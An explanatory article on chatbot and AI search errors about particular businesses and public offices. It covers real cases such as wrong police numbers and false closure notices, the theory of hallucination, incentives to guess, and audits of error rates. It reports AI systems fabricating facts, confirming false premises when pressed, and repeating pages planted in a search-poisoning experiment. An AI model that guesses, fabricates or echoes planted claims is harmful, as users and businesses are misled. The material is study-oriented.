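# Chatbot misstatements about real organizations and who pays to correct them

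## What is a chatbot misstatement about an organization?

People in Billings, Montana, who searched Google for the police department's non-emergency line found wrong numbers in the AI-written summary at the top of the results. One number reached an orthodontist's office and another a campus store, which had been getting misdirected calls for a couple of weeks, according to KTVQ's *Billings police*, a local television report.

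A chatbot misstatement about an organization is a false or misleading claim by a chatbot about what a particular organization is, does, offers, charges or requires. The organization may be a restaurant, a clinic or a city office. Giving the wrong phone number for a police department is one example. Google's AI gave bad advice when it told people to stick cheese to pizza with glue, but that doesn't count because it didn't misdescribe any particular pizzeria. Misleading claims count because even a literally true answer can send someone to the wrong place on the wrong day. For example, "The clinic gives free flu shots" is true of a clinic that gives them only one morning a year.

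### Own chatbots and general assistants

Some of these errors come from an organization's own chatbot, which it provides to speak for it to customers or the public. Others come from a general assistant, a chatbot or AI search feature that describes organizations it does not represent. Examples are ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the feature behind the Billings numbers. The developer is the company that builds and runs the model or search feature, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT and Google for AI Overviews.

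Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong price for a first visit to the imaginary Alder Street Clinic. If the chatbot is on the clinic's own website, the clinic can probably fix the error the same afternoon. It chose the documents the chatbot draws on, wrote or approved the instructions, and can switch the chatbot off. It most likely rents the model from a developer and cannot alter it, but it controls nearly everything else about the chatbot. A patient who reads the price on the clinic's site has good reason to take it as the clinic's word, whether or not a court would agree.

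If the same answer came from a general assistant, the clinic couldn't turn the assistant off and usually couldn't see how it produced the answer. The clinic could correct its own web pages, report the error and wait. The Billings police told Google about the wrong numbers, and KTVQ reported that a fix would probably take a few weeks. Earlier, after the department moved to a new building, Google's AI feature kept showing the old address, and the police had to report that too.

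Stefanina's, a family restaurant in Wentzville, Missouri, was in the same position in August 2025. Customers were arriving with deals they had read in AI Overviews, including a large pizza for the price of a small, and the restaurant refused to honor them. First Alert 4's *Please do not use Google AI to find out our specials* (2025) reproduced the restaurant's public post, which said "We cannot control what Google posts or says." The restaurant could hardly have said this about a chatbot on its own website.

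Customers could easily mistake an AI Overview for the organization's own statement, because the summary appears above the link to the organization's site and may draw on that site.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

Both sorts of chatbot use a language model, a program that predicts text. The developer trains the model on an enormous collection of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions of what comes next are close to what the writers wrote. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

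Suppose the text so far is "Alder Street Clinic opens at". The model might give "8" a probability of 50% and "9" a probability of 30%. If the clinic's hours appeared often in the training text, the most likely continuation will tend to be correct. If the clinic hardly appeared at all, the most likely continuation will be shaped by the hours of thousands of other clinics, but it will read just as smoothly. The facts a model can reproduce this way are its stored knowledge, and they do not change when the clinic changes its hours unless the model is trained further.

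Many systems add retrieval, which means they fetch documents or database records when a user asks a question and put them into the model's input. AI Overviews draws on Google's search results, and a clinic's chatbot might draw on the clinic's price list. The model still writes the answer by prediction, so the retrieved text makes some continuations much more likely but doesn't guarantee any of them.

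An error can come from the model's stored knowledge or from the retrieved material. A retrieved page may be out of date, a joke, or about a different clinic. The model may also leave out part of a correct page when it writes the answer.

From outside, it can be hard to tell which of these happened. In June 2025, people searching Google for the non-emergency police line in Salem, Oregon, got the private number of the husband of Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute. He began receiving voicemails about erratic drivers. Mitchell said in AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* that his number appeared nowhere else on the internet, so as far as she could tell the AI had made it up. The number's absence suggests that the AI didn't copy it from a bad web page, though it could still have been in the training text. The explanation offered in Billings may well be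 right, but it is weaker evidence because it came from a chatbot. A newsroom director asked Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search, and it answered that language models have difficulty reproducing precise strings such as phone numbers.

The usual research term for such errors is hallucination, which Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, defines as "plausible yet nonfactual content". He separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text supplied to the model, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality. His example of an intrinsic hallucination is a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that the regulator approved it. The term is an awkward fit for errors about organizations. A patient may bring the wrong amount of money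 because an assistant copied last year's price from last year's page, even though the assistant neither contradicted its input nor made anything up.

A claim is grounded if the retrieved or cited source supports it. A grounded claim can still be false, for example if the source lists last year's price. A true claim can be ungrounded if the chatbot drew it from stored knowledge and the cited page does not contain it. Adding a link does not make a claim grounded, and Chirag Shah, an information scientist at the University of Washington, told AARP that links can make matters worse because they give "a false sense of validity". *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a large experiment in which links and citations raised people's trust in AI search answers even when the links were wrong or invented.

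A chatbot can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the information is not known. A chatbot that replies "I can't find current prices for this clinic; please call" has misstated nothing, but the patient still doesn't know the prices.

Abstention matters to a theoretical result that Cossio presents, which is that hallucination is inevitable in any computable language model. Let f be a function that gives the one correct output for every input, and let h[i] be the model after stage i of its training. The model hallucinates with respect to f if

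∀i ∃s such that h[i](s) ≠ f(s),

that is, if at every stage there is at least one input s on which it departs from f. The proof runs through the model's successive states and constructs an f that disagrees with each of them somewhere, so every model fails against some f.

The theorem does not rule out a system that always either gives Alder Street Clinic's price correctly or abstains. The proof constructs f so that the model fails to match it, and f need not have any connection to the prices and opening hours of real clinics. The definition also counts every output other than f(s) as a hallucination, including "I don't know" wherever f has a different answer. Cossio concludes that, in practice, models cannot remove all their errors unaided and need outside help, such as retrieval and human checking.

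### Four kinds of misstatement

Misstatements about organizations sort fairly well by how the claim stands to the evidence. The answers in the table are all invented.

| Kind | What is wrong with it | Example for Alder Street Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | No source supports it | "The clinic has an X-ray room." It has none, and no page mentions one. |
| Overstatement | It drops a condition or limit | "Blood-pressure checks are free." They are free on Wednesdays. |
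| Entity confusion | It attaches the facts of another organization with a similar name or trade | "The clinic takes walk-ins." Alder Creek Clinic, across town, does. |
| Stale answer | It was true once and no longer is | "A first visit costs $70." The price rose to $90 in January. |

Real cases are harder to classify. The old address given for the Billings police is clearly a stale answer. The Salem phone number is a fabrication unless some source listed it as the police line, even if the number itself appeared in the training text. The Billings number that belongs to an orthodontist may be a fabrication rather than entity confusion, because an orthodontist shares neither a name nor a trade with a police department, and a made-up local number will sometimes belong to someone. The large pizza at the small price could be an invention or an expired offer that was still on some page. The restaurant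 said only that the specials "do not exist", which fits both explanations.

A misstatement can be of more than one kind, as when an assistant presents last year's Wednesday discount as this year's everyday price. Distinguishing the kinds is still useful because they call for different repairs. A clinic can find and update the old page behind an outdated answer, but a fabricated answer has no source page to update.

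### Who is involved and what an error costs

Four parties have a stake in a wrong answer: the user who asked, the front-line staff who meet that user, the organization, and the developer. Suppose a patient reads in a chatbot's answer that a first visit to the Alder Street clinic costs $70. She takes a morning off work and arrives with that amount. The receptionist explains, perhaps for the third time that week, that the price is now $90, and takes her complaint. The clinic then either gives up $20 or risks losing the patient, and the developer may never hear about it.

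The harms in that story are lost time, money and customers. People who rely on a wrong answer may also be harmed, and how seriously depends on the organization. A wrong pizza price can spoil an evening, while a wrong police number can delay a crime report, although KTVQ described only misdirected calls and no injury. In Wentzville, the harm fell mainly on the staff, because customers yelled at them over specials the restaurant had never agreed to. "It's coming back on us," said Eva Gannon, whose family owns the restaurant.

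Some of the burden falls on bystanders outside the four groups. They include Mitchell's husband, the campus store, and the police volunteers in Billings, who got calls meant for dispatch. Gizmodo (2026) mentions a programmer in Israel who started getting customer service calls because Google's Gemini chatbot was giving out his number.

Google told AARP that AI Overviews is about as accurate as its other established search features, that with billions of queries a day "there are bound to be some oddities", and that it uses the errors to improve its systems. It gave no accuracy figure. Even if these claims are true, they might not help Stefanina's much. A low error rate across billions of queries still produces many errors, and these may be unevenly distributed, so one restaurant's customers may repeatedly see the same false special.

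### How many people see these answers

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for the company. The Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users, according to Alphabet's October figures, cited by Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. AI Overviews, which people see without choosing to open a chatbot, had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May, according to Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*.

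In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half used chatbots, and about four in ten used them to search for information. Work and searching for information were the most common uses. Six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results, and another tenth were not sure whether they had.

None of these figures is specific to questions about particular organizations. The closest evidence comes from Aral and colleagues, who ran the same 12,000 Google queries across 243 countries in 2024 and 2025, so any change had to come from Google rather than from how people search. AI Overviews appeared in 7 countries in the first year and 229 in the second. In the United States, the share of queries with an AI answer rose from 42% to 67%. The queries came from collections of real searches, so the 67%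 applies to that sample and not to all American searches.

The topic and wording of a query strongly affected whether an AI answer appeared. Worldwide in 2025, 58% of health queries brought up an AI answer, compared with 13% of shopping queries. Queries phrased as questions brought one up 60% of the time, compared with 12% for navigational searches, where the person is trying to reach a known site. Someone who types "Alder Street Clinic" will probably see a list of links, while someone who asks what a first visit there costs will more likely get a written answer.

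## Why do assistants get particular organizations wrong?

Training leaves models with poor stored knowledge of small organizations and leads them to guess. The other causes of error are the pages an assistant reads and the questions people ask.

### Rare facts

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text and produces a base model. Post-training adjusts the base model to answer questions usefully. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model will produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true.

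The argument concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday isn't in a model's training data, the model can't infer it from anything else. Clinic prices are a little less arbitrary, since clinics in one town tend to charge similar amounts, but nothing about Alder Street Clinic implies that it charges $90 rather than $85.

Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts are missing from a model's training text. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 fish, and 30 of them are the only one of their species in the net. About 30% of the next catch will probably belong to species the naturalist hasn't caught yet. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how much the text leaves out.

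Let N be the number of training examples that answer questions of some kind, and let S be the set of questions that the training text answers exactly once. The singleton rate is sr = |S|/N. With at least 99% probability, the base model's error rate satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text.

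In an invented case with 100 million training examples about prices, a singleton rate of 30%, at least 200 plausible wrong prices for each question, and δ = 0, the floor is 0.30 − 0.01 − 0.015, or about 27.5%. With this much data the floor is close to the singleton rate, which is why the paper puts the result more simply, saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model can be expected to make errors on at least 20% of them.

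A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but pretraining discourages this. In ordinary text, a price almost always follows the words "a first visit costs", so a base model that fits the text well will also supply a price, usually a wrong one if it has never seen the clinic's. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual training objective tends to make the calibration error, δ, small. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had derived a similar lower bound on the error rate, but for a simpler setting without questions or "I don't know" answers.

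The paper's examples are birthdays and dissertation titles, so applying its result to small organizations is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A national chain's opening hours appear on thousands of pages, while Alder Street Clinic's price may appear only on its own site. The clinic's phone number probably appears on more sites, because online directories copy phone numbers from one another.

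In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models respond to names they can't know. They recombined pieces of real names into more than 60,000 plausible new ones, such as "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a very large collection of text. Any information a model gives about such a festival is therefore fabricated. When asked what a name meant, six small, freely downloadable models fabricated information in 33.4% of cases. Across all questions, the fabrication rate was 73.3% for Google's Gemma 3 and 7.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1.

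Jung and Gonen argue that the invented names are a reasonable stand-in for rare real ones. The models are too small and too old for the rates to carry over to today's assistants, but the gap between Gemma and Llama suggests that a model that lacks a fact need not make one up. However, the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

### Rewards for guessing

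Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks the information to answer, but it often doesn't. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

Suppose a model's best guess at the clinic's price has a 30% chance of being right, and that a right answer scores one point and abstaining scores zero. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing averages 0.3 points, which is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining is better. The two options score the same when a wrong answer loses 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 points.

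"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. Of the ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" might still rank below a fair answer containing a fabrication.

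None of these scores reflects the patient's lost morning or the receptionist's time, so a guess can improve a test score even when it is bad for everyone at the clinic.

The paper proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests. It doesn't measure how strongly the tests shape any particular product, and assistants do sometimes decline to answer. When the marketing agency Seer Interactive asked six AI models about itself in May and June 2026, they declined to answer 31% of the prompts, according to the agency's *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time* (2026).

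### Organizations with similar names

In July 2026, customers of Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, began asking the staff whether it was closing. The owner, Amanda Herrfort, told CTV News that nobody there had ever discussed closing. On July 18 someone sent her a screenshot of an AI Overview that gave July 31 as the closing date. According to CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery 'panicked'* (2026), the AI had mistaken her business for an Illinois bakery with the same name that was closing.

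Herrfort typed a correction into Google's AI search, which replied that it would fix the problem. The results appeared correct by the time CTV News reported the story. Meanwhile, customers had kept emailing, calling and walking in to ask, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that retold CBC's interview with her.

Google didn't explain how this error happened, but the search probably returned a recent closing notice from another Anna Mae's because it closely matched the words of the question. The model then likely combined several passages into one answer without checking which business each was about. *MES-RAG* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of searching a whole collection of documents at once, because similar texts about different organizations get mixed together. It proposes retrieving information separately for each organization.

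Assistants can confuse organizations whose names are only similar. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight company called Xarumei, built it a website, and put 56 questions about it to eight AI products. Perplexity, an AI search product, failed about 40% of the questions, mixing Xarumei up with the phone maker Xiaomi. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking how AI describes brands. Montti, a critic cited in PPC Land's article on the experiment, disputed that this was a failure, because Xarumei had none of the traces that real businesses leave online. He has a point, since an unknown name similar to a famous one is often a typing error. But assistants would make the same mistake with a real new business that had few traces online.

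### Stale and conflicting pages

Old pages stay on the web after the facts change. An assistant may retrieve last year's price list along with this year's, or find only the old one, and the user's question rarely makes clear which list applies.

It is often hard to tell whether an old page caused an error. In July 2026 a customer told Chanel Bush, who runs the Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, that an AI Overview listed the shop as permanently closed. Bush told News 5 Cleveland that the summary placed the shop at 4041 Erie Street, though it was open at 4081. When the station ran its own search, the summary showed the shop as open.

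Bush controlled the shop's Google profile, but that didn't prevent the error. Weitzenkamp (2026) reports in *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* that the answer became correct and then wrong again over several weeks, and that the AI at one point told Bush the shop had never existed. Each time she asked where the information came from, the AI named a different source, so its explanations don't help identify the cause. An old listing for an earlier business at 4041 would explain both the address and the closure, and would make the error partly entity confusion, but this is speculation.

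In the second half of his experiment, Makosiewicz deliberately created conflicting pages. He posted an FAQ on Xarumei's website denying various rumors, and planted three false accounts elsewhere that contradicted the website and each other. The most effective was a fake investigation on the publishing site Medium, which debunked some of the other false claims and then added its own.

Google's Gemini and AI Mode, Grok, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the Medium article's invented founder and Portland warehouse. Planted claims appeared in 37% to 39% of answers from models such as Gemini and Perplexity, but in under 7% of answers from two versions of ChatGPT, which cited the official answers 84% of the time. Anthropic's Claude used neither the website nor the planted pages and kept replying that the company didn't exist.

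The differences between products suggest that a lot depends on how each one finds and weighs its sources. The experiment covered one imaginary company and products from late 2025. An assistant would have more to check a false page against if it were asked about a real clinic with years of reviews and directory listings.

### Lost conditions

An assistant can also overstate what a page says even when the page is current, correct and about the right organization, because it is easy to leave out a short phrase such as "on Wednesdays" when summarizing. If one of Stefanina's specials ran only on certain days, an AI summary could have presented it as an everyday deal by leaving out the days.

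Sometimes a condition on an organization's web page never reaches the model. Many retrieval systems cut pages into passages and fetch only those that best match the question. If a page has the heading "Wednesdays only" and lists the free services further down, the system may fetch the list without the heading.

The correct answer can also depend on who is asking. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about cellphones. They leave such errors outside their theory because the errors can't be identified from the question alone. Similarly, a clinic may charge adults and children differently. If a parent asks "What does a first visit cost?" on behalf of a child, an assistant that gives the adult price without saying it is for adults misleads them.

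Little direct evidence shows how often assistants drop conditions. The nearest figure comes from researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, who found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in AI Overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Most of those claims lacked a citation, which is a different failure from dropping a condition. A careless checker might also miss a dropped condition and accept "Blood-pressure checks are free" because the cited page mentions free checks.

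### Questions with a false premise

Someone who asks "When does Alder Street Clinic's X-ray room close?" assumes that the clinic has one. Most questions of this form are answered with a time, so a time is a likely reply. But the clinic has no X-ray room, and to answer correctly, the assistant has to say so. Other questions, such as "Why did the health department fine the clinic?", presuppose a scandal.

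The wording of a question affects the answer even when the underlying fact is the same. In Jung and Gonen's study, models supplied information about invented names in 16.2% of cases when asked whether the thing existed, half as often as when asked what the name meant.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, ran a much larger test of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five prompts, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim was true. They focused on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and used models available in December 2025.

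These models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the prompts were most forceful. Switching reasoning on raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. The researchers also read 240 responses that supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt in its intermediate steps.

Chatbots are more likely to confirm a false detail when the questioner insists on it. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models about such a scene in each of roughly 1,000 films. On average, the models confirmed the scene in 41% of the films, and in 53% once the questioner had insisted. The researchers estimated that only about 12% of the films mention Hitler at all. After both questions, Claude Opus 4 had confirmed the scene in 9% of the films and GPT-5 in 68%.

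The tone of an answer gives the user little warning that it may be wrong. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) compared 500 ordinary questions from the discussion site Reddit with 500 that rested on a false premise, and the models answered both equally fluently.

Makosiewicz's experiment is closer to a real business's situation. Before he planted any false pages, he asked the AI products about celebrity endorsements and a defective batch of paperweights, all imaginary. The two ChatGPT versions handled 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly. When asked why everyone on X was praising the paperweights, Copilot made up reasons. Forty-nine of the 56 questions were leading, as PPC Land noted, so the results are weak evidence of how the products handle ordinary questions.

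Newer products with web access do better, at least on well-documented falsehoods. In July 2026, NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, asking about each story once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Google's AI Overviews also debunked the stories most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's summaries usually did not.

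Fact-checkers had already examined all 15 stories, though, and they don't usually check false claims about small organizations, such as that a clinic has an X-ray room. NPR also cites University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are sparse. There are usually few reliable sources about a small organization.

Methods that catch more false premises also tend to reject more true ones, according to *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026). In questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 96% of false premises but accepted only 31% of true ones. On simpler facts from the Wikidata database, it rejected 94% of the false ones and accepted 76% of the true ones.

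In a sample of 100 real chatbot questions, Wang and colleagues found that about 13 contained a false premise. At the rates for cancer questions, a checker would catch about 12 of those 13 but wrongly reject about 60 of the other 87. Even at the Wikidata rates, it would wrongly reject about 21. When the researchers weighted their results by this mix, simply answering the question did best overall. An assistant that screened for false premises might stop inventing an X-ray room at Alder Street Clinic but start wrongly denying that the clinic offers free checks on Wednesdays.

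### What organizations don't publish

Alder Street Clinic's website lists blood tests and vaccinations. It doesn't mention X-rays, because few organizations list everything they don't do. An assistant asked about X-rays therefore can't tell from the site whether the clinic offers them. A good answer would be that the site doesn't mention X-rays and the patient should call. The assistant makes an error when it answers based on what clinics usually have.

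*Sufficient Context* (2024) separated questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. When it didn't, the models still answered many questions correctly, but they often made up an answer instead of declining to give one.

The Anna Mae's error was also harder to avoid because a business that is staying open has no reason to announce it. Herrfort could only point out that nothing the bakery had published mentioned closing. Similarly, a company has no reason to publish that no attorney general has sued it, though Wolf River Electric might have wanted to after Google's AI described such a lawsuit.

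Publishing a refusal to answer may not help much. Xarumei's website declined to disclose its location, staff numbers or output, while the planted pages supplied all three. Search Engine Journal argued that generative AI favors pages with specifics because it is designed to provide answers. On that reading, the assistants used the planted pages more because they gave answers than because they were false. A clinic's page that reads "We have no X-ray room" at least gives the assistant an answer to use.

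### What retrieval removes, leaves and adds

Retrieval helps most with rare facts, and the other causes of error are harder to fix. If the clinic's current price is on a page and the system finds it, the model can give the price even if it wasn't in the training data.

| Cause | Effect of adding retrieval |
|---|---|
| Rare facts | Removes the problem if a correct page exists and the search finds it |
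| Rewards for guessing | Leaves the incentive in place when the search finds nothing clear |
| Entity confusion | Can add errors by fetching pages about a namesake |
| Stale or conflicting pages | Can replace old stored knowledge, but adds old and false pages as sources |
| Lost conditions | Leaves the problem, and can add to it by fetching only part of a page |
| False premises | Helps if a page contradicts the premise |
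| Silence | Leaves the problem, since there is no page to find |

Kalai and colleagues point out that a test with no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when the search turns up nothing useful.

Retrieval can also keep a model from using correct knowledge it already has. *In RAG We Trust* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the retrieved text. The model answered 83.7% correctly without any passages, but abstained in all 147 attempts when given true but off-topic ones. With normal retrieval, it was about six percentage points less accurate than with no retrieval, because the search sometimes failed to find the relevant text. One question it no longer answered correctly was which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for. The comparison with no retrieval is imperfect because the model needed different instructions when it had no text to read.

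Those questions were about famous people and things. For a small clinic, a model has little correct knowledge to lose, and abstaining is often the best it can do. But a model under such instructions has nothing to check a wrong page against. Other systems abstain less reliably. *Sufficient Context* found that models generally abstained less with retrieval than without it, even though the retrieved text was often inadequate. The strict instruction probably explains much of the difference between the systems.

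A general assistant searches the open web, where it can find namesakes, old listings and planted stories, whereas an organization can limit its own chatbot to its own documents. If Alder Street Clinic does this, its chatbot won't retrieve Alder Creek Clinic's walk-in policy. But it can still quote last year's price list if nobody has deleted it, leave "on Wednesdays" out of an answer, or give closing times for an X-ray room that the documents never mention.

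## How often do assistants misstate what businesses offer?

Published error rates for what general assistants tell people about businesses range from under 1% to 93%. Most of this spread comes from what the researchers counted, though the assistants also differ in quality. Some researchers checked only whether a recommended business exists. Others checked addresses, prices or product features, and some counted a missing fact as an error. Many of the studies also come from companies that sell help with how AI describes a business, and these companies benefit from alarming numbers.

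### Does the recommended business exist?

Two studies are by university researchers with no such interest. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked assistants to recommend primary care doctors, hospitals, nursing homes and financial advisory firms in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. A typical question was "What is the best primary care doctor in Denver? Name your top 3." They then looked up every recommended name in Medicare's files or, for financial advisory firms, the securities regulator's. A name counted as a match if the files listed it in the right city and state.

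One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, answered the same 2,010 questions with web search off and then on. The table gives the share of recommended names that matched.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Nursing homes | 32.7% | 71.2% |
| Hospitals | 48.3% | 52.5% |
| Advisory firms | 44.1% | 51.8% |

Search helped most with doctors and nursing homes, as one would expect if models lack stored knowledge of businesses that few web pages mention. Without search, the match rate for advisory firms also fell from 53.4% in the largest third of metropolitan areas to 36.6% in the smallest third. With search, that gap disappeared. Users had little chance of noticing the bad recommendations because the unmatched doctors often came with a title and a street address.

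The unmatched names in the table, including half the hospitals, aren't necessarily invented. The matching rule missed suburban and renamed providers, and it discarded any name that fitted more than one entry, which removed big firms such as Morgan Stanley. When Ibrahim and Zaki accepted doctors from anywhere in the metropolitan area, the match rate with search rose to 67.8%.

A name that matches a real doctor isn't necessarily a real recommendation either. When gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable model, named doctors without search, 4% of them matched the register. Every question asked for primary care, but only 11.4% of the matched doctors practiced it, about the same as the 13.5% in the register as a whole. The model apparently combined common first and last names, which sometimes matched a real doctor by chance.

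With search on, 56% of the unmatched doctors, or about a fifth of all the doctors recommended, appeared nowhere in the national register. This is only a rough guide to how many were invented, because some may be real doctors who don't bill Medicare, and an invented doctor may share a name with a real one in another city.

The models did much better with restaurants. Ibrahim and Zaki looked for each recommended restaurant on Google Maps. They found 70% of the downloadable model's recommendations, 96% of the OpenAI model's without search, and 99.5% of the OpenAI model's with search.

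Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, got a far worse result for restaurants. They sent five models nearly a million queries about 304 neighborhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each query was on behalf of an imaginary user with a stated age, sex, income and residential status. On average, 31.1% of the restaurants the models named matched no real local establishment. The rate was lower for newer models, at 24.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 23.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Turning on web search for GPT-6 Luna lowered the rate significantly in only two of the five cities.

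Differences in the questions asked probably explain much of the gap. Ibrahim and Zaki asked about whole cities, and the restaurants recommended with search typically had about three times as many Google reviews as an ordinary local restaurant. Chen and colleagues asked about one neighborhood at a time, so the models had to name more obscure places. A real restaurant across town also may not have counted as local. Unmatched names were more common in neighborhoods with fewer visitors and fewer Yelp reviews, which fits this explanation.

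Chen and colleagues also gave the models a list of 100 real restaurants in each neighborhood and told them to pick ten. The unmatched rate fell to almost zero. This is encouraging for anyone who can supply such a list, but a model can still get a real restaurant's closing time wrong.

### A census of restaurants in Bali

The fullest audit of this kind covers cafés, restaurants and bars in Canggu and Ubud, two tourist areas of Bali. For *Invisible to the Machine*, Pitenin (2026) tried to list every such venue before asking any assistant about them. He works for Norly, which funded the study and sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses. He published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data, which made it harder to pick convenient results afterward.

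The list came from Google's database of places, which returns at most 20 results per search. Whenever a search of one area of the map returned exactly 20, Pitenin assumed that it had missed some venues, split the area into four and searched again. He then added some venues that the assistants had named but his searches had missed, which brought the total to 4,776.

He then wrote 96 questions from the perspective of eight kinds of customer, such as a remote worker who wants a quiet café and a family with two small children. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, all with web search, answered the questions repeatedly over seven days. Their 2,208 answers contained 12,439 valid mentions of venues.

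Only one name looked invented, and it accounted for ten mentions (0.08%), while 93 mentions were recommendations for venues that had permanently closed. Pitenin concludes that fabrication is rare and that the practical problem in local recommendations is outdated answers.

The evidence on closures is firmer than on fabrication. In the end, 1,511 mentions (12.1%) matched no venue in the census. These included the closed venues and some real ones outside the two areas, but about 1,340 were names that Pitenin could neither verify nor confidently link to a listed venue. He called a name invented only when the evidence was strong, so the share of invented names could be anywhere from 0.08% to about 11% of mentions. It is probably near the bottom of that range, because another 941 mentions that at first matched nothing turned out to be nicknames, rebrands and variant spellings of real venues.

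Of 12,439 venue mentions, 93 (0.75%, or about one in 134) were of places that had closed. For users, the rate per answer matters more. The average answer named between five and six venues, so up to 93 of the 2,208 answers, or about one in 24, recommended somewhere that had closed. The true number may be higher, because the test would have missed closed venues that Google still listed as open.

### What the closure rate means for one business

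This test counts a recommendation as wrong only if the venue is not open, so the owner of an open café in Ubud can't use the 0.75% rate to estimate how likely an assistant is to misdescribe her café. The 93 mentions concerned just 14 venues, an average of nearly seven each, and every recommendation of those venues was wrong.

Pitenin's audit would count a mention as correct even if an assistant recommended a café for a late dinner when it closes at five, because the café exists and hasn't shut down. The audit also didn't check whether assistants described open businesses as closed, as Google's AI did to the Viridian Bookshop in Ohio. Most owners' businesses wouldn't appear in the results at all, since the assistants never recommended 85.6% of the venues in the census.

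The owner would learn little from asking an assistant a question only once, because the answer can change when the question is repeated. Pitenin measured the overlap between two answers to an identical question by dividing the number of venues named in both by the number named in at least one. The average overlap ranged from 0.22 for Claude to 0.45 for Gemini. If two answers are equally long, an overlap of 0.22 means they share a little over a third of their venues, and 0.45 means they share about three-fifths.

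Even a long run of correct answers leaves some doubt. If an assistant gets a shop's closing time wrong with probability p, independently each time, the chance of no errors in 100 attempts is (1 − p)^100, which is 5% when p is about 3%. After 100 correct answers, the owner could be fairly confident that the error rate was below about 3%, at least for that wording of the question and until the model or its sources changed.

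Bali may also be an unusually easy or hard place to describe. The questions were all in English, the venues were in areas full of tourists and travel bloggers, and businesses there open and close constantly. Pitenin reached the models through the developers' programming interfaces, which can behave differently from the apps customers use. He also limited Claude to two searches per question to save money.

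### Prices and features

Prices change and may appear on only one page, so a study that checks terms should find more errors than one that checks existence.

*AX is the New AEO* (Finder, Elovic and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed check of what assistants say about businesses' terms. The researchers work for ora, which ranks websites by how easily AI agents can read them, and they argue that making its site readable is the most effective step a business can take. An agent here is a model that searches and reads pages over several steps before answering. Four agents, two using Claude models and two using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, answered questions about what particular businesses charge, what features they offer and how to set up their products.

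For 131 of the businesses, the researchers captured the company's website in a full browser and extracted the facts it published. They then graded 2,499 answers against 31,127 facts. Agents misstated 4% of the facts and omitted 29% when they used only the company's site, compared with 6% and 45% when they used other sources.

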